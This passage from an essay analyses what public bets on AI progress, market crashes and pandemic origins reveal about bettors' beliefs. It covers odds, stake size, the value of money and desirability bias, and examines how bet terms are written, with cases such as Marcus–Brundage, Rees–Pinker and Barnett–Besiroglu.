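*Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) extends the idea to groups of any size whose members stake different sums. Each person gains or loses according to how far their score is above or below the group's average, weighted by stake. The payments balance, so no outside subsidy is needed. The proof that people do best by reporting honestly assumes that they care only about their expected winnings, which Lambert and colleagues consider reasonable for small sums. With large sums, a cautious person would have a reason to move their stated credence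 towards the other side's, because that shrinks the bet.

### What accepted odds reveal

Few public bettors use a scoring rule. Most just agree on odds, and onlookers then try to work out what each bettor believes. As Lambert and colleagues note, such bets can show at best that someone's probability is above or below some threshold.

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage announced a bet at 10:1 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Marcus is a scientist and author known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. If AI can do at least eight of ten demanding tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. Brundage breaks even if AI's chance of passing is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, so if he is betting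 to win, he should think the chance is at least that high. Marcus need only think it is below 91%, so the bet would suit him whether he were sure AI would fail or thought it 85% likely to succeed.

The 10:1 odds don't show that Marcus was unsure of winning. He and Brundage later added a note saying that the odds reflect Brundage's strong confidence, not a lack of it on Marcus's part, and advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. Even someone who thought Marcus was likely to win would have had reason to accept those odds. In *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, on the forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters put Brundage's chance of winning at 17%. Anyone who agreed with them would have been happy to take Marcus's side at even odds, and at 10:1 would expect to come out $16,260 ahead.

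The press misread another bet, made in March 2025 between Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, and Tamay Besiroglu, cofounder of the AI company Mechanize. Besiroglu bet that by March 2030 AI will be able to produce, on its own, number theory papers as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 2025 (Besiroglu, 2025, *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper*). According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu staked $250, and Litt agreed to pay three times that, $750, if Besiroglu won.

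Litt needed to be at least 75% confident (750/1,000) that AI would fail to expect to break even. The bet therefore implies that he put AI's chance of success at 25% or less and Besiroglu put it at 25% or more. New Scientist's *Mathematics is undergoing the biggest change in its history* (2026) described Litt as wagering that there was "only a 25 per cent chance" of success, but at 25% he would have expected to gain nothing from the bet. While negotiating, he called the event "quite unlikely", which sounds more like 10%. At 10% he would have expected to gain $150.

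These bounds apply only at the moment someone accepts the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quotes a statement in which Litt wrote that he now expected to lose, so his credence in AI's success had passed 50% while his bet was still at 3:1. He has since conceded.

The easiest way to avoid such misreadings is to publish both sides' probability estimates along with the stakes, as Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025) did in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. Remmelt staked $5,000 against Marcus Abramovitch's $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026, which makes the break-even probability 16.7%. Remmelt put the chance at roughly a quarter and Abramovitch at about 4%. By these estimates, Remmelt expected to gain $2,500 and Abramovitch $3,800. Less than two weeks later, Remmelt had lowered his estimate to one in eight, at which he expected to lose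 $1,250. He said so publicly and kept the bet.

### Why bettors want a margin

A person who bets at odds matching their own credence expects no profit and still has to arrange the bet, so most people ask for better odds, sometimes much better. Before the bet with Abramovitch, Remmelt had offered to risk $3,125 against $25,000 on a crash within the year, and said openly that he wanted to profit. He took the offer to imply a 12.5% chance of a crash, but the break-even formula gives 11.1%. Elsewhere he had guessed 40%, though without precise criteria for a crash. A reader who treated the offer as his estimate would have put his credence too low by a factor of more than three.

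Greed isn't the only reason for a margin. The other side's willingness to bet may be evidence that one is wrong, as Ruth and Omar's example showed. Losses also tend to hurt more than equal gains please. A commenter on Econlib worked out how much this second effect matters for someone who values money logarithmically, meaning that each doubling of their wealth is worth the same to them. With wealth *W*, such a person breaks even when

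*p* ln(1 + *T*/*W*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *S*/*W*) = 0

where *S* is their own stake and *T* is the other side's. In the commenter's example, someone risks $1,000 to win $100. With $20,000 to their name they need a credence of about 91.1%, hardly more than the usual 90.9%. With $1,500 they need 94.5%. These are the same odds as Brundage's, so the figures carry over to his bet if one multiplies everything by twenty. A bettor with $400,000 could go by the simple formula, and one with $30,000 should want to be almost 95% sure.

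The commenter was replying to a 2007 post by Caplan about people who say they are "sure" of something, refuse to bet on it at 100:1, and then offer even odds. Caplan considered whether they were bargaining, following a convention, or settling on the most obvious number, but his favourite explanation was that the prospect of losing money makes people admit how little they know. He observed that insisting on even odds is a poor way to bargain because it usually prevents the bet. But the commenter also thought that people often say "sure" when they mean something like 75%. In that case, refusing 100:1 and offering even odds is consistent, and the person has only used a vague word.

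### How large a stake should be

When Remmelt and Abramovitch announced their bet, a reader asked what advantage it had over one for $50 against $250. Abramovitch answered that small bets are a cheap way to send a signal, while larger ones force people to be at least a little more serious. That seems right, and one can put a rough number on it. If the attention and other extras that come with a public bet are worth *B* dollars to a bettor, the credence they need falls from *S*/(*S* + *T*) to

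(*S* − *B*) / (*S* + *T*)

Suppose *B* is $100. Someone in Litt's position would then need only 65% confidence instead of 75%, so onlookers could infer only that his credence in AI's success was below 35%. For a bet of Brundage's size, the same $100 lowers the required confidence from 90.9% to 90.5%. A bet shows little about beliefs when the total at risk is small compared with the other benefits of betting.

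Wealth also affects what a stake shows. Another reader of the market-crash bet noted that the size of a stake relative to someone's income and resources shows how serious they are, and that the raw sum makes rich people look more serious than they are. On Econlib in 2016, a commenter told Caplan that his wagers were "a pittance" compared with his salary. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) challenged Musk, one of the richest people in the world, to a bet about the future of AI. For someone with $200 billion, losing $500,000 is like losing 25 cents for someone with $100,000. The sum attracts attention, but a billionaire's decision to accept or decline such a bet would reveal little about their confidence.

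If one side is much wealthier than the other, there may also be no stake that suits both. In a discussion about whether AI would automate software engineering, a forum user named Ryan thought $10,000 might be too small to be worth the effort and suggested $50,000. The other person replied that this was a large fraction of their savings. Long odds make the problem worse, because the more confident side has to risk many times what it can win.

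*Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* argues that even a large stake can mislead about what the bettor believes if the money would be worth more to them in one outcome than in the other.

### When the money goes to charity

Giving the winnings to charity changes what we can infer from the odds about a bettor's beliefs. Suppose a bettor risks $20,000 of their own money to win $2,000 for a charity they like, values a dollar given to that charity at 50 cents, and places no value on donations to the opponent's charity. Winning is worth only $1,000 to them, so their break-even probability rises from 91% to 95%. If they think the opponent's charity does some good, losing is less bad for them and their break-even probability is lower.

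Stakes held by Long Bets grow slowly, which also raises the confidence a bettor needs, as in Gwern's formula. Even by the more generous figures in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, someone who accepts a 16-year bet there purely to benefit the charity should be at least 75% confident of winning, although the odds are even.

Marcus and Brundage went further and pledged that each would donate his own sum whoever wins, so the bet affects only where the money goes. Compared with each man donating to his own favourite charity, Brundage will redirect Marcus's $2,000 if he wins and lose control of his own $20,000 if he doesn't. The ratio is still ten to one, so his break-even probability is still 91%. But he may have much less than $20,000 at stake. If he thinks a dollar to Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as a dollar to his own, he is risking the equivalent of $4,000 to gain $400. If he thinks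 the two charities are equally good, he has no financial reason to care who wins, and the odds put no bound on his credence.

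## Keeping what you expect apart from what you want

Brundage risked $20,000 on AI's success in his bet with Marcus. They agreed that passing eight of the ten tests would be strong evidence of *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI able to do most of what people can do with their minds. They added a note that nobody should take either side of the bet as a sign of wanting AGI, or of wanting it soon. Brundage expects very rapid progress by default, but he isn't sure that pace is ideal and thinks there should be "brakes". Marcus also worries about rapid progress, unless researchers make major advances in aligning AI with human values at the same time. The two men seem to disagree much more about what will happen than about what should happen.

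### A catastrophe neither side wanted

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, made a bet that he hoped to lose. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article he wrote with his opponent, Rees recalls that he began writing about the dangers of biotechnology in 2002 and found that some better-informed colleagues thought a catastrophe even more likely than he did. He predicted on Long Bets that one episode of "bioterror or bioerror", beginning before 2021, would cause a million casualties in the space of six months. By bioerror he meant an accident as harmful as an attack.

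In 2017 the Harvard cognitive scientist Steven Pinker took the other side of Rees's bet for $400, with the winnings going to charity. Pinker argued that any specific, extreme kind of event that has never happened is unlikely, and that few people want senseless destruction and fewer still could engineer a superbug. Rees replied that rare, extreme events account for most of the risk, much as one market crash can wipe out years of gains. They disagreed about the probability, but both wanted Pinker to win.

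Early in 2020 the Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* noted that no such event had happened yet. Covid-19 then killed far more people than Rees's threshold required. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, so the result depended on where the virus came from. Pinker would not have accepted the bet without that exclusion. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts thought the virus had passed to humans from animals, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men immediately agreed by email that they couldn't rule out a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. They put off the decision, although Rees would have been happy to lose and Pinker to win.

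According to the science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men, they agreed in 2022 that Rees would win if two public health agencies from a list of 11 stated by the end of 2024 that a lab leak was more likely than not. In *Betting men*, a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explains that the original bet was too vague to settle because neither man had expected events to be so ambiguous. He says they took the criterion and deadline from a question on Metaculus.

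Ridley believed that Rees had been right about the pandemic, but he predicted that bureaucratic inertia would save Pinker $400. Most of the 11 agencies had expressed no view, and one of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. Metaculus' question *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved to no, which made Pinker the winner under the agreed rule. Shortly before the deadline, Pinker had told Ridley that he would probably win, but also that he put the chance of a lab leak at 60%, so he thought it more likely than not that Rees had been right. Rees also thought the odds had tilted towards the lab.

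Later findings haven't settled the scientific question. Within weeks of the deadline, Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA now favoured a lab origin with low confidence, but the CIA was not on the list. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, 23 members of a World Health Organization advisory group write that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin.

When Ridley congratulated Rees on winning, Rees answered that he hoped nobody would ever find out what happened in Wuhan, because identifying a villain would worsen relations between the United States and China. He had earlier hoped that there would be no catastrophe. Neither hope was a forecast, and he kept both separate from his judgement about the virus.

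### What an extra dollar is worth

A bettor's hopes and interests can still affect the odds they will accept. Suppose someone with credence *p* can pay *x* for a contract that pays $1 if AI succeeds at some task. An extra dollar would be worth *a* to them if AI succeeds and *b* if it doesn't. If AI succeeds they gain 1 − *x* dollars, each worth *a*, and if it fails they lose *x* dollars, each worth *b*. They break even when

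*pa*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*bx*

and solving for *x* gives the highest price they should pay:

*x* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

If a dollar is worth the same either way, *a* equals *b* and the price is *p*. Suppose three people all put AI's chance of success at 25%. The first would value a dollar equally in either case and would pay up to 25 cents. The second would value it twice as much if AI succeeds and would pay up to 40 cents. The third would value it half as much if AI succeeds and would pay up to about 14 cents. An onlooker who reads these prices as probabilities will think the three disagree about AI's chances.

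The formula is for small bets, since a large win or loss would itself change what a dollar is worth. It is easier to remember in terms of odds:

*x* / (1 − *x*) = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*a* / *b*)

The odds at which someone will bet are the odds they believe in, multiplied by the relative worth of money in the two futures.

For someone who values money logarithmically, as in the last section, doubling their wealth halves the value of an extra dollar. The second person could be a programmer whose wealth, counting future earnings, would halve if AI succeeded. The third could be an investor whose wealth would double because they own shares in AI companies. If money were worthless after the event, nobody would pay anything for the contract.

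Outside interests can also make a bet stronger evidence of belief. The mathematician Litt bet at 3:1 that AI would not write first-rate papers, which by the simple formula implies that his credence in AI's success was at most 25%. But suppose AI's success would put his career at risk and so make money twice as valuable to him. Losing the bet would then hurt him twice as much, so he should have accepted only if his credence was at most one in seven, or about 14%.

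Hope by itself does not enter the formula. Suppose AI's success would be worth *V* to someone, for reasons unrelated to money. They get *V* if AI succeeds whether or not they bet, so it adds *pV* to the expected value of both options and cancels out. Two consistent people, one who longs for AGI and one who dreads it, should pay the same price for a bet if they have the same credence and would find money equally useful in each future. Hope can still influence someone's credence or make them unwilling to take one side.

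### Ramsey's neutral propositions

Ramsey's way of keeping a person's wishes out of the measurement starts with an *ethically neutral* proposition, meaning one whose truth makes no difference in itself to how much the person values anything else. For most people, whether a coin lands heads is neutral. Offer someone a good prize on heads and a poor one on tails, or the other way round. If they don't mind which, and *c* is their credence in heads, then

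*c* × good + (1 − *c*) × poor = *c* × poor + (1 − *c*) × good

Since the two prizes differ in value, *c* must be one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* shows where neutrality matters in this derivation. If someone cared about heads for its own sake, they might value the good prize differently depending on how the coin fell, and then the two sides of the equation would no longer contain the same two values.

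Ramsey used a neutral proposition with a credence of one half to measure how much a person values different outcomes, then used those values to measure the person's credences in other propositions. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a version of the theory that doesn't need neutral propositions. In practice, hardly anyone who cares enough to bet publicly on AI is neutral about the outcome. To infer bettors' credences from their bets, onlookers would need to know how much each bettor would value money in each future, which bettors seldom disclose.

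A strictly proper scoring rule doesn't solve this. Under the quadratic rule, someone who weighs the possible penalties by what money would be worth in each future will choose the stated probability *r* that minimises

*pa*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*br*²

The best *r* is again *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). The programmer who believes the probability is 25% does best by stating 40%, although the rule was supposed to reward honesty.

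Joseph Kadane and Robert Winkler studied the problem more generally in a 1988 paper, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*. They compared scoring rules, lotteries, and promissory notes as ways to learn an expert's credence. All three give the right answer if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the expert. If it isn't, the lottery method still works as long as the expert has nothing else to gain or lose from the event, which Kadane and Winkler call the *no-stakes condition*. Under that condition, the other two methods also become accurate as the payments shrink towards zero. Small stakes therefore remove the distortion from ordinary caution about risk, but not the distortion from a job or a shareholding. Nau (1995), in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*, similarly concludes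 that small gambles reveal probabilities "distorted by marginal utilities for money", which are the *a* and *b* of the formula.

### Bets as insurance

Stephen Hawking gave an example in *A Brief History of Time* (1988). In 1975 he bet the physicist Kip Thorne that the X-ray source Cygnus X-1 was not a black hole, although they were both about 80% certain that it was. He called the bet an insurance policy. If black holes didn't exist, much of his work would have been wasted, but he would at least win four years of the magazine *Private Eye*. If he lost, he owed Thorne one year of *Penthouse*. If a year of either magazine is counted as equal, his break-even probability was 20%, which was about how likely he thought he was to win, so he could expect no profit on average.

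The economist Noah Smith made the general case in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013). He thought people often mistakenly judge a bet's risk by itself, when it depends on everything else the bettor owns. Smith had bet the economist Brad DeLong that American inflation would exceed 5% by July 2015. They bet pizza dinners, and DeLong gave him 50:1 odds, so it looked as though Smith put the chance above 2%. But Smith had also made the opposite bet with Patrick Chovanec, giving Chovanec 25:1. If inflation passed 5%, Smith would win 50 dinners and owe 25. If it didn't, he would lose one and win one. He couldn't lose overall either way, so the two bets together showed nothing about what he expected.

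The actual terms were a little less safe than that. DeLong (2014), in *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!*, gives a second condition, that unemployment must not have averaged below 6% over the same year. Unless the bet with Chovanec had the same condition, Smith would have lost 26 dinners if inflation had been high and unemployment low. A bettor who wants to hedge needs both bets to have the same wording as well as cover the same event.

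Smith also imagined betting that Sarah Palin would become president, to soften his sadness if she did. By the formula, this bet is worth paying extra for only if a dollar would do him more good when he was sad. Sadness alone doesn't make money more useful, though a dollar may do him more good then if it buys something that cheers him up.

Other economists disagreed about how often bettors hedge. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), Alex Tabarrok accepted Smith's example but doubted that it was typical. He argued that there are far more possible futures than assets to buy, so most bets can't be hedged cheaply. He had once bet Caplan on how an expert would answer a question, and nobody could hedge that on a stock exchange. Caplan argued in Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* that ordinary people think about their bets and their investments separately. When they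 bet on inflation, they think about inflation, and they may leave their investments alone for years.

Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog with Tabarrok, took Smith's side. He thought people barely care how a small bet changes the makeup of their wealth, so they make such bets to express themselves, much as they support a sports team. To learn what someone really thinks, he would look at whom they married and how they spend their money and time. In *Some points on betting*, Dourado generally agreed with Cowen that assets nobody can trade, such as a career, always make up a large part of a person's portfolio.

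Caplan's account seems to describe better how people make small bets. Few bettors with a few hundred dollars at stake will work out what money would be worth to them in each future, and that sum is too small to insure a career. Larger bets on AI deserve more suspicion, because many people in the field own shares in AI companies or work for one. Even then, hedging may explain only part of the odds. Abramovitch, for example, put the chance of an AI market crash at about 4% when he bet against one. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to him after a crash, he should bet as though the chance were about 8%, which is still far below the 16.7% at which his bet breaks even.

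### When hope changes the forecast

In the cases so far, the bettor's credence has been sound and only the price has been misleading. Psychologists have also tested whether wanting something makes people think it more likely. Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl reviewed the experiments in *The Influence of Outcome Desirability on Optimism* (2007). In the classic design, people know what share of a deck is marked and predict whether the next card will be a marked one. A marked card wins them money in some rounds and costs them money in others. People predict a marked card more often when it would win them money. But Krizan and Windschitl found much weaker evidence that desire affects people's answers when they are asked for a probability instead of a guess.

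That is mildly encouraging for bettors who set odds, since they have to estimate a probability, but less so for those who bet at even money and only have to pick a side. A card player knows the composition of the deck, while nobody has comparable information about AI in 2030, so hope has more room to influence the estimate.

In *Is Optimism Real?* (2012), Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested whether people believe their own hopeful forecasts. They asked American football fans to predict the winner of a single game. About half predicted a game involving their favourite team, and the others predicted a game between two teams they were neutral about. A correct prediction earned either $5 or $50. Fans of a team were much more likely than neutral participants to predict that it would win, even for $50. The optimism was also strong among people whose later answers suggested that they believed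 their predictions, and having money at stake does not correct a sincere mistake that people can't see.

Some people refuse to bet against what they want even when they can't lose money. In *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (2018), Carey Morewedge, Simone Tang and Richard Larrick offered college sports fans a free bet that paid $5 if their own team lost. In two of the studies, more than 45% turned it down. Optimism can't explain this, because the bet was worth taking if the team had any chance of losing. The researchers concluded that fans refused because accepting would make them doubt their own loyalty. They found the same reluctance among supporters of presidential candidates. People were more willing to accept when the bet paid more.

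People may refuse a bet out of loyalty rather than doubt, which is another reason to distrust Kant's inference from refusal. An engineer who has spent ten years building AI systems may refuse to bet against them out of loyalty, and a campaigner against AI may refuse to bet on its success for the same reason. Neither refusal reveals much about the person's forecast. Rees's bet shows that people can overcome this reluctance, and it is more informative because he bet on an outcome he did not want.

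Political scientists have studied a different problem, which is people giving answers they don't believe. Democrats and Republicans often answer factual questions differently, each side favoring its own party. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber paid some participants for correct answers. This reduced the gap between the parties by more than half, and also paying a smaller amount for "don't know" reduced it by about 80%. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna also found in *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015) that small payments narrowed the gap in what partisans reported about the economy. Evidently many people had been answering to support their party, and stopped when doing so meant losing money.

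The blog post *Accepting Betting* (2013), which summarises an earlier version of the study by Bullock and his colleagues with 795 participants, points out that the payments made people's answers less biased but had not been shown to make them more accurate. Two partisans may both still be wrong after their answers move closer together.

Tabarrok, who called a bet "a tax on bullshit", claimed that even small bets change what people say, because they make people more careful and precise. The survey experiments support the claim that small bets change what people say, but they are weaker evidence about bets on technology. Their questions had answers that someone could look up, participants received their payments soon afterwards, and none of them had built a career on an answer. An expert who bets on AI waits years for the result and usually has a public position to defend, which may matter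 more to them than the stake.

An expert's forecast may even be biased towards an outcome they don't want. On Long Bets, Pinker argued that "pessimists are seen as serious and responsible, optimists as complacent and naive". If he is right, some people will exaggerate dangers they would hate to see, because doing so makes them look serious and responsible. The survey results suggest that a bet could discourage this exaggeration if the stake is worth more to them than the reputation, but the football results suggest that a bet will do little if the expert sincerely believes the exaggerated forecast.

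### Which remedies work

A written disclaimer like Marcus and Brundage's is the easiest remedy and worth including. It can stop onlookers from reading a wish into a forecast, but it doesn't change the bettors' incentives or correct any bias in their estimates. It would be more useful if each bettor also described what they stand to gain or lose, apart from the bet, if the event happens.

Sending the winnings to charity also helps keep what bettors expect apart from what they want. When Long Bets holds the stakes in advance, the result makes neither bettor richer or poorer, so a programmer can't use such a bet to insure their income. Marcus and Brundage's pledge that each will donate his own sum whoever wins has the same effect. In the price formula, *a* and *b* then depend on what the charities could do with the money in each future. A charity that retrains programmers might need the money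 more if AI succeeds. Bettors can avoid this distortion by choosing charities whose work has little to do with the question.

The two men said they wanted to contribute to public discussion through concrete predictions, not to make money. Their pledge removes a wrong motive for betting, but it also removes much of the financial reason to be careful. If Brundage also values Marcus's charity, he has little to lose from being wrong beyond embarrassment.

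Disclosing shareholdings would give onlookers some idea of *a* and *b*. Suppose someone has 60% of their wealth in AI shares and expects those shares to triple if AI succeeds. Success would then multiply their total wealth by 2.2. If they value money logarithmically, a dollar would be worth about 45% as much to them as it would if their wealth stayed the same. If they think success is 25% likely, they should pay only about 13 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AI succeeds. An onlooker who knew about the shares could work backwards from the 13 cents to the 25%.

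Economists had argued about such disclosure before bets on AI became common. In Marginal Revolution's *Must you bet your views?* (2009), Cowen worried that an obligation to bet would become a tax on ideas. He asked how scholars would feel about having to reveal their investments, which he called their "real bets", and said that he still favoured privacy. Caplan responded by publishing the basic facts of his portfolio on Econlib. For a voluntary bet, it seems reasonable to ask roughly what share of someone's wealth depends on the outcome, without asking for exact sums. Employment matters as much and is usually already public.

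Tabarrok's remedy is to let chance choose the forecaster's side. In 2012 the election forecaster Nate Silver offered to bet one of his critics that Barack Obama would win re-election, and the public editor of the *New York Times*, which published his blog, objected. In Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit*, Tabarrok replied that Silver's model gave odds of between 3:1 and 4:1, so he should have been willing to take either side at those odds and let a coin toss decide which. Better still, he suggested, the newspaper could stake part of Silver's salary on a randomly chosen side and tell him which one only after the election, so that he would have no financial reason to hope for either candidate.

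This gives Silver only a weak incentive to be accurate, although Tabarrok also thought it would make him "very interested in the accuracy of the forecast". Suppose Silver believes that Obama's chance is 75% but publishes 90%, and the newspaper arranges a contract at $90 that pays $100 if Obama wins. Silver expects to lose $15 if the coin makes him the buyer and to gain $15 if it makes him the seller, so on average the false forecast costs him nothing. It only slightly increases the typical size of his gain or loss, measured as the square root of the average squared result, from about $43 if he publishes 75% to $46 if he publishes 90%. For a contract that pays $1, the average squared result equals the expected penalty under the quadratic rule, which is smallest when he publishes his true credence. A forecaster who dislikes risk therefore has a slight reason to be honest.

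Letting a critic choose the side would give Silver a stronger reason to be accurate. A critic who also thought the chance was 75% would sell him the contract at $90, and he would expect to lose $15. This arrangement suits someone who publishes probabilities and claims they are right. It is less useful for two people who already disagree, because each already wants a particular side. A coin toss, for example, could have left Marcus betting on AI and Brundage against it.

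## Writing the terms and choosing a judge

Marcus and Brundage wrote out ten tasks, a cost limit and several footnotes to define what it would mean for AI to succeed by the end of 2027, and they still left the decision to a panel. Anyone who turns a disagreement into a bet faces the same difficulty. They can choose a narrow measure, such as a test score or a company's revenue, which almost anyone can check, but it may have little to do with the claim in dispute, so the person who was wrong can win the money. If they describe the claim itself instead, somebody has to judge whether it has come true, and both people can end up convinced that they won.

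Making one term of a bet exact doesn't help if the result depends on something else, as Rees and Pinker found when their bet depended on the origin of a virus.

### A crash that the terms would miss

Before he found an opponent for his bet on an AI market crash, Remmelt asked readers how to define a crash without ambiguity. It could be a 40% fall in venture capital for AI start-ups, a 30% fall in chatbot subscriptions, data centres unable to cover their debts, or whatever a majority of readers voted to call a crash. Remmelt and Abramovitch settled on three conditions and agreed that a crash meant at least two of them:

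- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Anyone can check these figures, but none measures investment or share prices. Remmelt thought a crash would most plausibly happen on the investment side, while customers mostly kept paying for their subscriptions. A reader asked how that scenario could meet the conditions, which seemed to require AI companies' revenues to fall by at least half.

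Remmelt and Abramovitch explained why they had rejected more direct measures. Investment could fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as high interest rates or tariffs. One huge funding round for SpaceX or Stripe could shrink AI's share of venture capital. If the bet depended on the size of OpenAI's or Anthropic's next funding round, a small top-up might count as a collapse. Remmelt also worried that Anthropic's executives would behave like homeowners in a downturn and refuse to sell shares at a lower price unless they had to, which would hide a fall in the company's value. He called the final conditions a compromise and accepted them partly because he had asked for long odds.

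He gave up most of his claim in the compromise. OpenAI earned about $13.1 billion in 2025, so its revenue would have had to fall by 88% to meet the bet's condition. In the first months of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both passed their thresholds for that year too, which made two of the three conditions impossible, and Abramovitch asked for his money. From then on, AI shares could have lost most of their value without changing the result. In October, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quoted a report that OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion below earlier projections. A shortfall like that might start a crash, and it was more than twelve times the bet's threshold for OpenAI, but it was irrelevant to the bet.

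When Remmelt lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to one in eight, he still thought a crash fairly likely. The two estimates differed partly because he expected a crash by 2029 and the bet ended in 2026, and partly because of how the bet measured a crash.

Some prediction markets define a crash in ways closer to what most people mean by the word. Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* counts a sustained fall of 20% in the shares of seven large technology companies, but these include Apple and Tesla, whose shares can fall for reasons largely unrelated to AI. Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop by X date?* requires a fund of such companies to lose 35% within ten trading days, so a slow slide of 60% over a year might not count. Manifold's *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?* requires at least three major news outlets to call the downturn an AI crash or equivalent, so the result depends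 partly on how journalists describe it. Any of these definitions would have suited Remmelt's argument better than revenue did, though Abramovitch would presumably have wanted shorter odds.

### Seven milestones from 2022

In April 2022, a post on the forum LessWrong put the chance of AI becoming extremely dangerous within three to seven years above 30%. Two researchers, Barnett and Besiroglu, thought this was strongly overstated and replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven milestones and offered to bet at even odds that no more than one of them would happen before 2026. They also offered a version lasting until 2030, with odds of 3:1 in their favour. Two readers accepted. Tomás B. bet $500 on the 2026 version, and Nathan Helm-Burger risked $1,500 to win $500 on the 2030 version.

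Matthew Barnett, who had written the offer with Besiroglu, reviewed the milestones in November of the same year. He was shocked by how poorly he had reasoned about almost all of them.

| Milestone | Barnett's later comment |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | The trend pointed to over 90% within a few years, and guessing scores 25% |
| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or one that would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | Computing power for training was doubling every six months, which would easily be enough |
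| Over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator | About 80% of the problems needed only routine methods |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | A program could pass all the checks without being correct |
| A gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | Christiano may have exaggerated how hard this was |
| A robot that loads and empties a dishwasher reliably, at close to human speed | Probably still a sound prediction |
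| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in a lifetime |

The terms were precise. Those for the dishwasher, for example, required an error rate below 1% and named a blog post as the source for the human speed. But Barnett hadn't checked for himself how hard the MATH benchmark was. He had taken the word of others, including its makers, that it was very difficult. After a Google model scored over 50% on it in mid-2022, he downloaded the problems and found many that an ordinary online calculator could solve. He also learned that the previous best score, 6.9%, came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already old model.

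Barnett also had not extended the existing trends to the deadline. A quantity that doubles every six months grows 128-fold in three and a half years. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that past trends implied he would lose unless progress slowed down a lot. Anyone could have done that calculation in April 2022, including the many readers who declined the bet.

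The rule that combined the milestones also worked against the two men. Suppose each milestone had a probability *q* of happening before 2026, independently of the others. The chance of at most one happening would be

(1 − *q*)⁷ + 7*q*(1 − *q*)⁶

which is only 44% when *q* is 25%. At even odds, they needed each milestone to have less than about a 23% chance. In reality the milestones weren't independent, because better models tend to do better on several tests at once. If all seven had stood or fallen together, a 25% chance for each would have given Barnett and Besiroglu a 75% chance of winning. A bettor who looks at seven unlikely events one at a time can easily miss how much depends on the way they are linked.

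Judging the larger dispute by these milestones might also have given the wrong answer. Barnett thought AI would pass all of them well before it became AGI. The original poster imagined AI becoming extremely good at software while still poor at driving and handling objects, and thought only the MMLU and APPS milestones likely in that future. On this view, an extremely dangerous AI could arrive before most of the milestones were met.

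Even these terms left room for argument. OpenAI announced in March 2023 that GPT-4 had averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the milestone required over 80% on each of 57 subjects, which an average can't establish. When Britain announced plans for a £900 million supercomputer, somebody asked whether it would meet the spending milestone, and Barnett pointed out that the milestone referred to the cost of a single training run, not the cost of the machine. The terms also excluded models trained on the test questions, which people outside the company can rarely check.

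Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu on 23 December, so nothing was left to settle at the deadline of 1 January 2026. They would have lost anyway, because by then models had scored over 90% on MATH and won gold at the Olympiad.

### A Turing test with a rulebook

Kurzweil and Kapor designed an experiment based on the Turing test to settle their bet, rather than using a number that someone else publishes. Alan Turing, who proposed the test in 1950, hadn't specified how long the conversation should last or how expert the people in it should be, so Kurzweil (2002) set detailed rules for both in *A wager on the Turing test*. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) agreed that the stakes would go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

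A committee of three people runs the test: Kurzweil, Kapor, and a third member with a middle-ground view whom the two choose together. If either man is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation appoints someone to represent the views in his essay for the bet. The committee picks three judges and three *foils*, the people the judges must tell apart from the computer. Each judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, or 24 hours in all. The judges then call each candidate human or machine and rank the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or exceed those of at least two foils.

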